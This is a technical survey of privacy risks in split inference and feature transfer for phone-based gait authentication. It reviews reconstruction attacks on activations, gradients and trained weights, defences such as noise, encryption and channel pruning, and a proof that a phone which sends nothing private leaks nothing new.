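where μ is the share of input values set to zero and a larger σ means less noise. If the phone erases everything, μ is 1 and ε is 0, so the output reveals nothing.

The researchers tested ARDEN on three image datasets and on an app that predicts its user's mood from typing and movement. A cloud model given raw accelerometer readings was right 82.4% of the time. Zeroing and noise reduced the accuracy of a normally trained split network to 57.2%. When the cloud trained its layers on both noisy and clean examples, accuracy recovered to 80.1%. The loss was larger for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, where accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%.

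The accelerometer test used an ε of 9.8, a very weak privacy guarantee that allows one changed item to make an output about 18,000 times as likely. Accuracy hardly changed until ε fell to 2.4, which limits that factor to about 11. With ε below 1, the noise lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

The true ε for a whole feature vector could be much larger than even these values, because ARDEN's formula appears to count the change in only one activation. The limit *B* controls how much any single activation can change, but one altered reading can change many activations at once, and the cloud sees all of them. The usual accounting for this kind of noise adds up those changes.

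ARDEN's test of reconstruction was also limited. With strong noise, a decoder could barely recover images of handwritten digits, but the test came seven years before DRAG, and the decoder did not use a large image generator.

*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) combines noise with averaging in split learning with many clients. It adds noise to the inputs and then averages the activations of a group of clients, so that the server running the middle layers works only with the average. Across four image datasets, this increased the error in reconstructed pictures by up to 50% and reduced their structural similarity to the originals by up to 40%. However, the clients have to trust a second server, which receives each client's activations separately and calculates the average. Averaging would also be a poor fit for gait authentication, because it mixes the walks of people the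 system has to tell apart.

### Training the layers to leak less

Adding noise to the activations affects useful and private information alike. Another approach is to train the network so that its activations contain less private information.

Osia and colleagues did this with the same contrastive loss as the gait system but chose the pairs differently. Two recordings counted as similar if they showed the same activity, whoever was moving. Training therefore removed many of the differences between the activations from different people's walks. Gender became harder to predict from the activations, while activity recognition accuracy rose slightly at the deepest cut, from 93.2% to 94.2%. With photographs, the method reduced the accuracy of face recognition among 100 celebrities to 2.3%, where guessing would give about 1%. Gender recognition accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

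Training can remove private information from the activations when the task doesn't depend on it. Gait authentication has to determine whether two walks belong to the same person, so it depends on the walker's identity, which is also the secret. Removing that identity would make the activations useless for authentication.

NoPeek and DISCO, from 2020 and 2021, try to prevent reconstruction more generally. NoPeek adds a penalty to the loss during training:

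loss = (task loss) + ρ × dCor(φ(*x*), *x*)

The distance correlation, dCor, is high when inputs that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. Reducing it makes the activations depend less on the input, and ρ sets how much weight this reduction gets in training.

DISCO deletes some channels before upload. A channel is one set of outputs, such as those from a single filter. DISCO trains the module that chooses which channels to delete against an inverse network, which learns to reconstruct the input. The module learns to delete the channels that most help this reconstruction.

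Lei and colleagues tested DRAG against both defences at their strongest settings, with DISCO deleting half the channels. In the table, similarity is MS-SSIM after layer 12, and accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures the protected network classified correctly.

| Defence | CLIP-ViT: similarity | CLIP-ViT: accuracy | DINOv2: similarity | DINOv2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 79.9% | 0.76 | 83.8% |
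| NoPeek | 0.45 | 77.9% | 0.50 | 83.2% |
| DISCO | 0.08 | 78.0% | 0.57 | 82.9% |
| DISCO, adaptive attack | 0.46 | 78.0% | 0.76 | 82.9% |

Neither defence reduced accuracy by more than about two points. NoPeek made the reconstructions worse, but on CLIP-ViT their content similarity was still 0.81, compared with 0.93 without it.

DISCO seemed to stop DRAG completely on CLIP-ViT because the attacker didn't know which channels DISCO had deleted, and so was trying to match meaningless values. But Lei and colleagues noticed that deleted channels tend to have smaller values, so their adaptive attack ignores channels whose values are small on average. This brought the similarity back up to 0.46 on CLIP-ViT and to 0.76 on DINOv2, as high as with no defence. Testing a defence only against existing attacks can therefore make it look much better than it is, because an attacker who knows how it works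 can adapt.

The results for PFO support the same conclusion. At an early cut, a milder version of DISCO that deletes a tenth of the channels reduced structural similarity only from 0.95 to 0.92, and NoPeek reduced it to 0.79.

Transformers offer another option that needs no retraining. For tasks where the order of the patches doesn't matter, such as classification, the phone can shuffle them before processing. Lei and colleagues trained a small classifier to work out where each patch belonged. It found the exact position only 21% of the time but was usually close, and some reconstructions showed the main features of the original picture.

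NoPeek and the contrastive method also have a practical weakness, since both change the weights of φ. If the cloud supplies φ, the cloud company has to apply a defence against itself. Osia and colleagues suggest that users or a third party could test the layers before trusting them.

### Sending fewer numbers

LightSplit, the method that Cihangiroglu and colleagues developed for split learning, makes the activations smaller. If the layer at the cut produces a vector *z* of 4,096 numbers, the client might send only 512:

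*z̃* = *R*ᵀ*z*

*R* is a table of random numbers fixed before training. Each number in *z̃* is a different weighted sum of all the numbers in *z*. In the accelerometer example, the phone would send two weighted sums of its four activations, so the cloud would have two equations for three unknown readings.

The upper layers can still work with the mixtures because a large enough number of random mixtures approximately preserves the distances between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Examples of different categories therefore stay apart. LightSplit can also add a penalty during training that pulls examples of the same category together, to remove differences between them.

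The main test used SDAR, an attack that trains an imitation of the client's layers together with a decoder. On CIFAR-10, sending an eighth of the activation values reduced the structural similarity between its reconstructions and the original images from 0.83 to 0.52, and sending a thirty-second reduced it to about 0.35. With a compressor that the client trained for the task, the eightfold reduction lowered similarity only to 0.68, presumably because training made the compressor keep the most informative parts.

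How much accuracy LightSplit loses depends on the task. It lost 3 to 6% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 13.7% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The largest loss was about eight percentage points. Some of these results are worse than the paper's abstract suggests, which says the method keeps more than 95% of the accuracy.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues give no formal guarantee. The server knows *R*, and they cite a theorem showing that someone with a good generator can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has values. DRAG and PFO also combine a generator with incomplete information, so similar attacks might recover more than SDAR did.

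The penalty that pulls examples together works by training the client's layers, so a system like the gait one can't use it if those layers are frozen. Even with the penalty, the server can still learn what an average example of each category looks like. That may be harmless for pictures of cars, but in gait authentication the category is one person, so the average example is the owner's typical walk.

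### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption avoids leaking private data through activations by letting the server compute on values it can't read. The phone encrypts the activations, the server runs the upper layers on the encrypted values, and only the phone can decrypt the answer. The protection depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, not on where the network is split or how good the attacker's image generator is.

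Encryption slows the computation. In *Pacifo*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reduce the slowdown by encrypting only part of the network. They train ResNet20, a small image classifier with nine main blocks, on CIFAR-100, then freeze the first six or eight blocks and fine-tune the rest for a new task. The frozen blocks are public, so the client can run them on the original picture without encryption. The server runs the remaining blocks, which stay private because they are the company's own work.

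This form of encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so the server can't simply replace negative numbers with zero. Pacifo scales the values to lie between −1 and 1 and uses a curve that comes close:

0.495*x*² + 0.5*x* + 0.0656

The curve is never off by more than 0.07, and Li and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on accuracy after fine-tuning.

With eight frozen blocks, Pacifo took 16.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and classified 88.2% correctly. With six, it took 135.1 seconds and classified 92.6% correctly. An earlier method that ran the whole network under encryption took 426.5 seconds on the same type of processor. The client and server exchange about 11 megabytes for each picture, which contains only 3,072 numbers. A higher security level, intended to withstand future quantum computers, increased the six-block version's time to 256.5 seconds.

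Freezing layers reduces the computation done under encryption, but the encryption is what keeps the activations private. Pacifo covers only the use of a finished model, and the server trains its layers beforehand on unencrypted data. The gait system's upper layers have to learn from the owner's walks, so moving them to the cloud under the same scheme would also require encrypted training, which Pacifo doesn't support.

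## What does keeping activations on the device guarantee?

The attacks on split inference all start from activations that the cloud has received, and in feature transfer the cloud receives none. If the phone sends nothing else that depends on its owner's walks, the cloud learns nothing new about them, however much computing power it has and however easy the layers are to invert. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't rely on the layers being frozen. Its weak point is the assumption that the phone sends nothing private, which crash reports, backups and even the timing of a download can violate.

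### Measuring what the cloud learns

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a secret 32-bit number has 32 if every value is equally likely. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *V*), is the average amount by which seeing *V* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the idea as a slogan:

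initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty

In one of Smith's examples, a program copies the last 5 bits of a secret 32-bit number to a public output. This leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 bits of uncertainty. A program that always outputs zero leaks nothing, because its public output is independent of the secret. Computer scientists call this independence noninterference.

### The proof

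Let *X* be the owner's private data and *V* everything the cloud sees. Let *K* be everything the cloud already had, including the public walks, the layers φ, its own random choices and anything it knew about the owner from elsewhere. The proof has two premises:

- Nothing the phone sends depends on *X*. It could work out every message, and when to send it, from what the cloud has sent and from random numbers unrelated to *X*.
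- The cloud has no other source of new information about *X*, such as spyware on the phone.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. The cloud's first message depends only on *K*.
2. The phone's reply depends only on that message and on some random numbers, *R*.
3. Each later message depends only on earlier ones, *K* and *R*, so the whole exchange depends only on *K* and *R*.
4. The cloud sees nothing beyond *K* and this exchange, so *V* depends only on *K* and *R*.
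5. Since *R* is unrelated to *X*, seeing *V* does not change the probability of any possible value of *X*:

P(*X* = *x* | *V*, *K*) = P(*X* = *x* | *K*)

The cloud's uncertainty about *X* is the same before and after the exchange, so *I*(*X*; *V* | *K*) = 0, where the vertical bar means "given". If the cloud knew nothing relevant beforehand, this simplifies to *I*(*X*; *V*) = 0.

The result concerns only new information. If the same company runs a health app and already knows that the owner has a bad knee, feature transfer doesn't remove that knowledge.

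Any attack on the traffic is a computation on *V*, and by the data processing inequality, no computation can extract information that *V* lacks. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) includes this inequality among the properties that any good measure of leakage should have. The paper's own measure, maximal leakage, measures the largest factor by which seeing *V* improves the chance of guessing any secret that might be related to *X*. It is zero exactly when *X* and *V* are independent. Zero leakage therefore means that the traffic does not help an attacker guess the owner's gender or state of health, or reconstruct the spectrogram.

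The proof also holds if the cloud is dishonest. A cloud that tampered with the layers would learn nothing as long as the phone still sent nothing private, although tampering can do other kinds of harm.

### Applying it to the gait system

Wang and colleagues' arguments about activations and upper-layer weights both work because the phone computes these values from its owner's walks and uploads no private data.

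The proof works only if several other values that the phone computes from private walks also stay on the phone. Wang and colleagues do not mention these values, which include the distance between two walks, the decision to accept or reject, the average and spread of the distances, and the number of times the system has wrongly rejected its owner. All are tiny compared with a feature vector, and a developer might not think of them as private data.

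The structure of the upper layers doesn't need to be secret, and neither do the random weights from which training started. Unlike the trained weights, they don't depend on the owner's walks, so they would reveal nothing about the owner to the cloud.

### What freezing contributes

The table changes one feature of the gait system at a time, assuming that the phone sends nothing private unless the row says otherwise.

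| Change | What the cloud learns about the owner |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing new |
| The phone continues to train the downloaded layers and keeps the result | Nothing new |
| The frozen layers are fully connected instead of convolutional | Nothing new |
| Anyone can invert the frozen layers exactly | Nothing new |
| The phone freezes one layer instead of three | Nothing new |
| The phone downloads no layers and trains the whole network | Nothing new |
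| The layers stay frozen, but the phone uploads its activations | Whatever the activations reveal |

The proof therefore doesn't depend on the layers being frozen, convolutional or deep. Even if the frozen layers returned the spectrogram unchanged, their output would reveal nothing to the cloud, which never receives it. Uploading the activations removes the guarantee for any choice of layers.

Freezing φ makes the arrangement practical. The cloud finishes training φ before the phone begins, so the cloud needs no feedback from the phone. In split learning, by contrast, the two sides train together.

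This removes one reason for an uplink, but an app may have others. If the company wanted to improve φ using its users' walks, for example, it would need some information from their phones. Federated learning could supply this information, but its updates depend on private data.

### Other routes to the cloud

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that local inference "answers only where computation occurs". They examined the public documentation for four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. One, Microsoft's Recall, saves snapshots of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses the snapshots without using the cloud. But diagnostics, screenshots attached to feedback, and requests for information about web pages travel by separate paths. For all four systems, the documents do not establish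 whether users receive adequate notice when data goes to another tool or a remote service.

The most obvious exception is cloud inference. An app that normally runs its network on the phone might send activations to a server when the battery is low. This is split inference, which the proof does not cover.

Crash reports can carry private data because they often include part of the program's memory. Castro, Costa and Martin (2008), in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, crashed a simple web server by sending it an overlong request from an invented customer. The Windows XP crash report contained the customer's name, credit card number and embarrassing purchase. If the gait system crashed during training, its memory would contain the owner's spectrograms and activations.

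Castro and colleagues developed a safer kind of crash report. Their software works out which conditions an input must meet to cause the same crash, then sends the developer a different input that meets them. If a fraction α of all possible inputs meets these conditions, the report reveals −log₂ α bits about the original. For example, if one input in 1,024 meets them, it reveals 10 bits. A report on a real fault in Microsoft Word revealed only 0.2% of the bits in the user's document.

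Telemetry, the routine reporting of how people use an app, can reveal private facts in very short messages. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc.*, Flo's period-tracking app sent Facebook, Google and other companies records of what its users did, along with device identifiers. Flo had promised to keep health data private, according to the complaint, but it gave the records descriptive titles. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app recorded the event "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", a title that was enough to reveal she was pregnant. The FTC (2021) announced a settlement with Flo.

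Backups can upload the trained layers. By default, Android copies almost all of an app's data to the user's Google Drive, up to 25 megabytes per app, according to Android Developers' *Back up user data with Auto Backup*. With two layers frozen, the gait system's upper layers take up roughly half a megabyte, so they would fit within that limit. Developers can exclude the weights or turn backups off.

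Since Android 9, phones have encrypted backups using the owner's PIN, pattern or password, so Google should not be able to read the weights. But Android uploads a backup only when an app's data has changed. If only retraining changed that data, Google could tell from an upload that the phone had retrained, even if another company ran the gait service. The proof therefore has to hold separately for each company that receives anything from the phone.

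Some apps have to send a result off the device. For example, a bank that used gait as a second identity check would need to know whether the phone had accepted the person carrying it. Smith gives the similar example of a password checker, which has to reject wrong passwords and so always reveals a little about the right one. An accept-or-reject message carries at most one bit, while a distance sent as a four-byte number could carry up to 32, so the bank should ask only for the decision.

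### What a download request can reveal

Feature transfer needs at least one request from the phone, and the request is harmless only if its content and timing don't depend on private data.

Take the content first. An app could download several sets of frozen layers, which are small, and try them all on the owner's walks. It could then request the much larger set of public feature vectors for whichever layers worked best. The gait experiments used three training datasets and three cuts, so there would be nine possible requests. The information in a message *M* can't exceed its entropy, *H*(*M*):

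*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *H*(*M*) = sum over all possible messages *m* of P(*m*) × log₂(1/P(*m*))

If all nine requests were equally likely, *H*(*M*) would be log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If 80% of phones made the same request and 2.5% made each of the others, *H*(*M*) would be only 1.3 bits, because the cloud could usually predict the request.

Timing can leak information even when the content is encrypted. Secure Shell, a system for controlling remote computers, sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it. Issa and colleagues cite an attack that used the timing of these messages to reduce the number of possible passwords by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits.

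The gait system could also leak information through the timing of downloads. The phone retrains when it has wrongly rejected its owner too often, which may mean that an injury or illness has changed the owner's walk. The leak is hypothetical, since Wang and colleagues don't describe a new download at each retraining, and a phone that kept its feature vectors wouldn't need one. But the vectors take up hundreds of megabytes, so an app might delete them to save space and download them again each time. The cloud operator would then be able to tell when the phone retrained.

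Suppose 2% of owners have an injury in a given week, and their phones send a request with probability 60%. Other phones send one with probability 5%, perhaps because their owners have new shoes. Among 10,000 phones, 120 of the 200 with injured owners would send requests, as would 490 of the other 9,800. A request would therefore raise the cloud's estimate of the probability that the phone's owner is injured from 2% to about 20%.

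Owners whose phones send a request are ten times as likely as average to have an injury, and an insurer might be very interested in that group even though the leak is small in bits. About 6.1% of phones send a request in any week, so *H*(*M*) is 0.33 bits. The message carries only about 0.03 bits about injuries, because most requests have other causes. Even an owner whose phone sends a request is probably not injured, so the cloud's best single guess doesn't change. Over a year, the weekly messages would add up to at most 17 bits.

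Averages can also hide rare but serious leaks. Smith compares two programs, adapted here to a 128-bit secret. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and outputs 1 otherwise, which leaks about 16 bits on average. The second always outputs the last 17 bits, so it leaks slightly more on average. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an attacker with a one in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing it. Crash reports carry the same kind of risk, because a phone may send nothing private for months and then upload a copy of its memory.

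A phone can avoid the timing leak by keeping the feature vectors, or by downloading them on a fixed schedule whether or not it needs them. It can also send dummy requests, which make the real ones harder to pick out. *I Send, Therefore I Leak* (2019) models this for low-power wireless networks, where each real message reveals that some event has occurred. Random delays are another option, but Issa and colleagues found that adding independent noise to each message generally works less well than rounding. In the gait case, rounding could mean holding every request until the first day of the next month.

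### Enforcing the condition on a phone

Users can't easily check that an app sends nothing private, but the operating system can limit what the app can send. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Android does this for features such as Live Caption, which captions speech and other audio. These features run in an isolated environment without permission to use the internet. A separate component handles their network traffic, and Google publishes that component's code so that outsiders can inspect it.

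One of the component's channels can only download machine-learning models that Google specifies in advance and supplies to everyone. This channel would suit feature transfer well. Another uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a phone fetch an item from a database without revealing to the server which item it fetched. This would hide which of the nine sets of features a phone requested, but not when it made the request.

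The component also supports federated learning, using a protocol called secure aggregation that shows the server only the total of many phones' contributions. Features can also log performance and stability data, which Google limits to information that doesn't identify the user. Private Compute Core therefore restricts what leaves the phone, but some data is still sent.

Android Developers' *Google AI Edge SDK* says that AICore, the Android system module that runs Google's Gemini Nano, has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. But the app that requested the output receives it and may have its own internet access. For this reason, Chung and Badhe assess AICore separately from the apps that use it.

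### Comparison with differential privacy and encryption

Differential privacy and encryption offer different guarantees, and both allow something that a phone with no private uplink can't do.

| | No private uplink | Differential privacy | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The cloud learns nothing new | One person's data has a limited effect on the result | The server can't read the data it processes |
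| Protects against | Anyone who sees only the phone's traffic | Anyone who sees the result | Anyone without the key |
| Attacker's computing power | Unlimited | Unlimited | Limited |
| Main cost | The phone does all the private computation | Lower accuracy | Slow computation |

Differential privacy adds noise to results computed from private data to limit each person's influence on them. This limit, set by ε, holds even if an attacker knows everybody else's data. If a company collects raw data and adds the noise during training, people are protected from the model's users but not from the company. If each phone adds noise before uploading, the noise also limits what the company can learn. When the limit covers everything a phone sends, an ε of 3 allows a maximal leakage of up to 4.3 bits. Only an ε of zero matches the guarantee of a phone that sends nothing private, and then the message contains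 no useful information about its owner.

The noise usually lowers accuracy, which is why Wang and colleagues objected to it in 2020. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model fine-tuned to sort AG News stories by topic. Its accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy and 75.3% with an ε of 3. VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, lost less, falling from 90.7% to 82.5%. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests detected no memorised training text, but that the model still performs worse than models trained without differential privacy.

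Companies may also overstate the guarantee. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises nobody will be able to identify a person in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) offers organisations a way to assess such claims.

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on limits to the attacker's computing power, while the proof for feature transfer does not. Issa and colleagues explain that under the usual standard, semantic security, an attacker with a realistic amount of time gains almost no advantage from seeing the encrypted message. The encrypted message still depends on the private data, so an attacker with unlimited time might be able to recover that data.

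Wang and colleagues considered homomorphic encryption too demanding for phones, and Pacifo is faster than earlier methods but still slow. Encryption also hides only a message's contents. If a phone sent encrypted walking data to the cloud whenever it needed to retrain, the timing of those messages would still reveal when its owner's walk had changed.

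## What leaks if the trained layers or their updates are shared later?

This setup keeps new information about the owner from the cloud only while the upper layers and the gradients used to train them stay on the phone. Either may leave it later if a backup uploads the trained layers, a developer publishes them in a finished model, or a company trains them jointly on many users' phones.

Researchers have recovered private data from both gradients and trained layers without tampering with the frozen layers. A gradient computed from a single example can reveal that example's feature vector exactly. Trained layers usually reveal less, but the risk is greatest when the training set is small, as it is with one person's recordings.

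### How a gradient reveals its input

Take one neuron in the first layer that the phone trains. Its output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature vector *h*, plus a constant called the bias:

*y* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes as *y* goes up. Raising the weight *w*₁ slightly changes *y* in proportion to *h*₁, because that is the number it multiplies. Raising the bias changes *y* by the same amount as the bias. The gradients are therefore:

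gradient for the weights = δ*h*

gradient for the bias = δ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives *h*. In the accelerometer example, the readings (3, 1, 4) produced the activations (2, 0, 4, 5). If δ is 0.1, the weight gradient is (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.1. The server divides and gets (2, 0, 4, 5). It also has the frozen layers, so it can solve for the readings as before, even though the phone has never uploaded an activation.

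After a single training step, sending new weights leaks as much as sending gradients. The server can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get each gradient multiplied by the step size, and the step size cancels in the division.

This simple division doesn't work with the gait system's contrastive loss, but the gradients still leak information. Suppose the phone trains one fully connected layer and measures the distance between its outputs for two walks. The bias adds the same amount to both outputs, so it doesn't affect the distance and its gradient is zero. The weight gradient is δ(*h*₁ − *h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the feature vectors of the two walks. If *h*₁ is the owner's (2, 0, 4, 5), *h*₂ is a stranger's (1, 0, 3, 1) and δ is again 0.1, the gradient is (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4).

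The cloud supplied the strangers' vectors, so it needs only δ to recover the owner's. In joint training it would also know the layer's current weights, which for a single pair narrow δ to a few possible values. It could try each value with each stranger's vector and keep the results that look like a real walk.

### Why batches and small updates make this harder

Phones usually average gradients over a batch of examples. Suppose a second example has the feature vector (0, 3, 1, 2) and a δ of 0.3. Adding the two examples' gradients gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.5, 2.25, 1.75, 2.75), a weighted average of the two feature vectors that matches neither. Other neurons have different values of δ, so they mix the same vectors in different proportions. The server learns which combinations of the vectors are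 possible, but needs something else to separate the individual vectors.

Training fewer weights also reduces what can leak, because the server receives only one gradient value per trained weight in each update. LoRA is a common way to do this. It keeps a large table of weights frozen and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. The width of the narrow tables is called the rank. For ViT-Small, a vision transformer, full training gives the server about 21 million gradient values per update, while LoRA with a rank of 128 gives it about 3.5 million.

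These figures come from *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the smaller updates were safe. It assumed a server that sees each client's update and searches for a picture that would produce the same gradients, much as attackers on split inference search for one that would produce the same activations. An existing attack, GIAS, does this search with an image generator trained on similar public pictures.

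GIAS often put patches in the wrong places when it reconstructed pictures from LoRA updates. A vision transformer adds numbers called position embeddings to each patch to record its position. LoRA training normally keeps these embeddings frozen, so the server never receives their gradients, and many rearranged pictures fit the remaining gradients almost equally well.

Badiya and colleagues therefore had the server prescribe a slightly different network, with trainable position embeddings at the input of every later block. With one CIFAR-10 picture per update, this change raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of GIAS's reconstructions from 15.77 to 25.91 decibels, a gain of 10.14 decibels that corresponds to roughly a tenth of the squared error. Structural similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.79. When the rank was reduced to 16, the gain in signal-to-noise ratio was 10.67 decibels.

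Larger batches gave more protection. Structural similarity with the added embeddings fell to 0.63 for batches of 4, 0.24 for 16 and 0.11 for 32. It was also only 0.22 to 0.24 when each client trained on 16 pictures for several steps before sending its update. So the strongest results depend on a client that uploads after one step on one or a few pictures, and on a server that already knows the labels.

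Clients would have little reason to object to the added embeddings, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, at 97.8% compared with 97.7%. Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it alters no weights and follows the announced protocol. This stretches the term, because the server chooses the network partly for what its gradients reveal. In the gait system, each phone chooses the structure of its own upper layers, so the cloud can't choose one that leaks more. But joint training requires all the phones to use the same structure, so someone would have to choose it for all of them.

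### Recovering text from adapters

Attackers can recover text even from large batches. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked language models with small trainable modules, called adapters, between their frozen layers. Each adapter compresses its input into fewer numbers and then expands it again. The attack applies the division above to each neuron that does the compressing, which gives one mix of the batch's vectors per neuron.

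The server then runs every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary through the frozen first layer and checks whether the result is a combination of the mixes. If so, the word was probably in the batch. Next, the server builds sentences from these words, discards those that break rules of grammar or meaning, and runs the rest through the frozen layers up to a later adapter. It then applies the same check to that adapter's gradients to find which sentences fit.

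These checks are possible because the frozen layers are public, so the server can compute the exact vector each word would have produced on the client's device.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three models and three sets of short texts, and measured how many of the original words and two-word sequences it recovered. With batches of up to 8, it recovered more than 99% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered all of them on all three datasets, even with batches of 128. For GPT-2 Large, it recovered all of them on the dataset with the shortest sentences, but none on the two sets of film reviews at batches of 64 and 128.

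GPT-2 is probably harder to attack partly because its adapter is smaller. The attack can recover no more distinct words than the adapter has bottleneck neurons, and in the paper's main setting GPT-2's adapter has about a third as many as Qwen's. Large batches of reviews probably contained too many distinct words for GPT-2's adapter. The paper suggests that GPT-2 is harder to attack because each word's vector depends only on earlier words, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen works the same way.

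A walk isn't made from a fixed vocabulary, so the cloud couldn't list and test every possible recording, but it could test recordings it already had. If the owner also used the company's fitness app, a similar check might show whether the gait system had trained on a particular walk from that app.

### Reconstructing pictures from finished layers

A backup or a published model contains the final weights but not the gradients of individual steps. Recovering training data from the final weights is harder than from those gradients, because thousands of steps have contributed to the weights. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) recovered data this way in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, using a theory of which weights training converges to.

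The theory concerns classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident. Once the classifier gets every training example right, training continues to increase its confidence. For certain networks, the weights then settle into a pattern that separates the two categories by the widest possible margin. At that point they satisfy a stationarity equation:

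θ = sum over all examples *i* of λ*ᵢ* *yᵢ* ∇*g*(*hᵢ*)

Here θ is the list of trained weights, *g* is the classifier's output, and ∇*g*(*hᵢ*) describes how that output changes with each weight for example *hᵢ*. The label *yᵢ* is +1 for one category and −1 for the other. λ*ᵢ* measures how strongly the example shaped the weights, and is zero for examples far from the boundary between the categories.

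For a single linear layer with weights *w*, the output is *w* · *h*, so the gradient ∇*g*(*hᵢ*) is *hᵢ*. The trained weights are then a weighted sum of the training vectors. An attacker can't recover all the vectors from one sum, but a larger classifier gives the attacker more equations.

Oz and colleagues trained classifiers to sort pictures into two groups, each using 100 pictures of either dishes of food or plants and animals. One of four frozen vision transformers (ViT, DINO, DINOv2 or CLIP) turned each picture into 768 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units learned from those. Each of the classifier's weights, about 385,000 in all, gave one equation. The unknowns were 768 numbers and one λ for each of the 100 pictures, or 76,900 in total.

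The attack starts with 500 random vectors and adjusts them, along with their λ values, until the right-hand side of the equation comes close to the actual weights. Repeating this 50 to 100 times with different settings gives 25,000 to 50,000 candidate vectors. The attacker then inverts a candidate to get a picture, as in the attacks on uploaded activations.

Each inversion takes about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so the attacker can't try every candidate. In their main tests, Oz and colleagues chose the best 40 using the real training data, which an attacker couldn't do. They then found a practical alternative, based on the fact that good candidates from different runs tend to resemble each other. They sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 groups and inverted only the averages of the 45 largest. Those 45 inversions would take a little under a day.

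Many of the reconstructions clearly resembled particular training pictures. ViT and DINO gave the best reconstructions. DINOv2 was harder to invert, and with CLIP the attack often recovered the right kind of object but not its details. Nearly all the two-group classifiers scored above 95% on new pictures, so the attack did not depend on a classifier that had only memorised its examples. In a separate test, most of the vectors that could be recovered were already recoverable after about 2,000 training steps, well before accuracy stopped improving.

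The method still has narrow requirements. Every classifier had reached zero error on its training examples and was trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The attack works much worse without weight decay, and it struggles with single linear layers. Oz and colleagues recovered some vectors from classifiers trained on as many as 2,000 examples, but they recovered a smaller share when the training set was larger or the classifier was smaller.

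The theory does not cover the gait system's contrastive loss. Larger outputs always reduce cross-entropy, but the contrastive loss stops pushing a stranger's walk away once the distance reaches 1.5, so nothing keeps the weights growing towards the widest margin.

A similar equation could still hold if the phone used weight decay and trained until the weights stopped changing. The gradients from the examples would then exactly balance the shrinkage from weight decay, so the weights would again be a sum of gradients, this time from pairs of walks. Wang and colleagues measured training time to a loss of 0.05, which need not be a point where the weights have stopped changing.

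If the equation did hold, feature transfer would make it easier to solve, because the cloud already has the strangers' feature vectors. With three frozen layers, the phone trains about 82,500 weights, each of which gives one equation. Twenty recordings of the owner, at 640 numbers each, contain only 12,800 unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, but the small size of the upper layers is little reassurance.

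### Learning to read the weights

A more recent attack, described in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025), uses a trained network instead of the theory. The network takes a classifier's weights as input and outputs one of the classifier's training pictures. To produce examples for it, Maciazek and Allison trained about 2.6 million imitation classifiers, known as shadow models, on small sets of pictures they had chosen themselves. Each was quick to train because most of its layers were frozen. Training the reconstruction network took up to three days on one graphics card.

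The attacker needs to know the frozen layers, the training method, the size of the training set and roughly what kind of data it contained. The attacker doesn't need the random starting weights if they know how the training program generates them.

Maciazek and Allison counted a reconstruction as successful if it was about as close to a real training picture as the nearest similar picture in a large dataset. Some reconstructions pass this test by luck, especially when there are many training pictures to match. The researchers therefore also measured how often reconstructions matched an unrelated training set, and adjusted the threshold until only 1% did. The table shows the success rate at that threshold.

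| Task | 10 training pictures | 40 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 22% | 4.5% |
| Recognising one person's face | 39% | 4.3% |

Face recognition is the closest of these tasks to gait authentication. The classifier learned to tell one person from everybody else, and only a tenth of its training pictures showed that person. When the training set had ten pictures, the attack was reconstructing the only one of that person.

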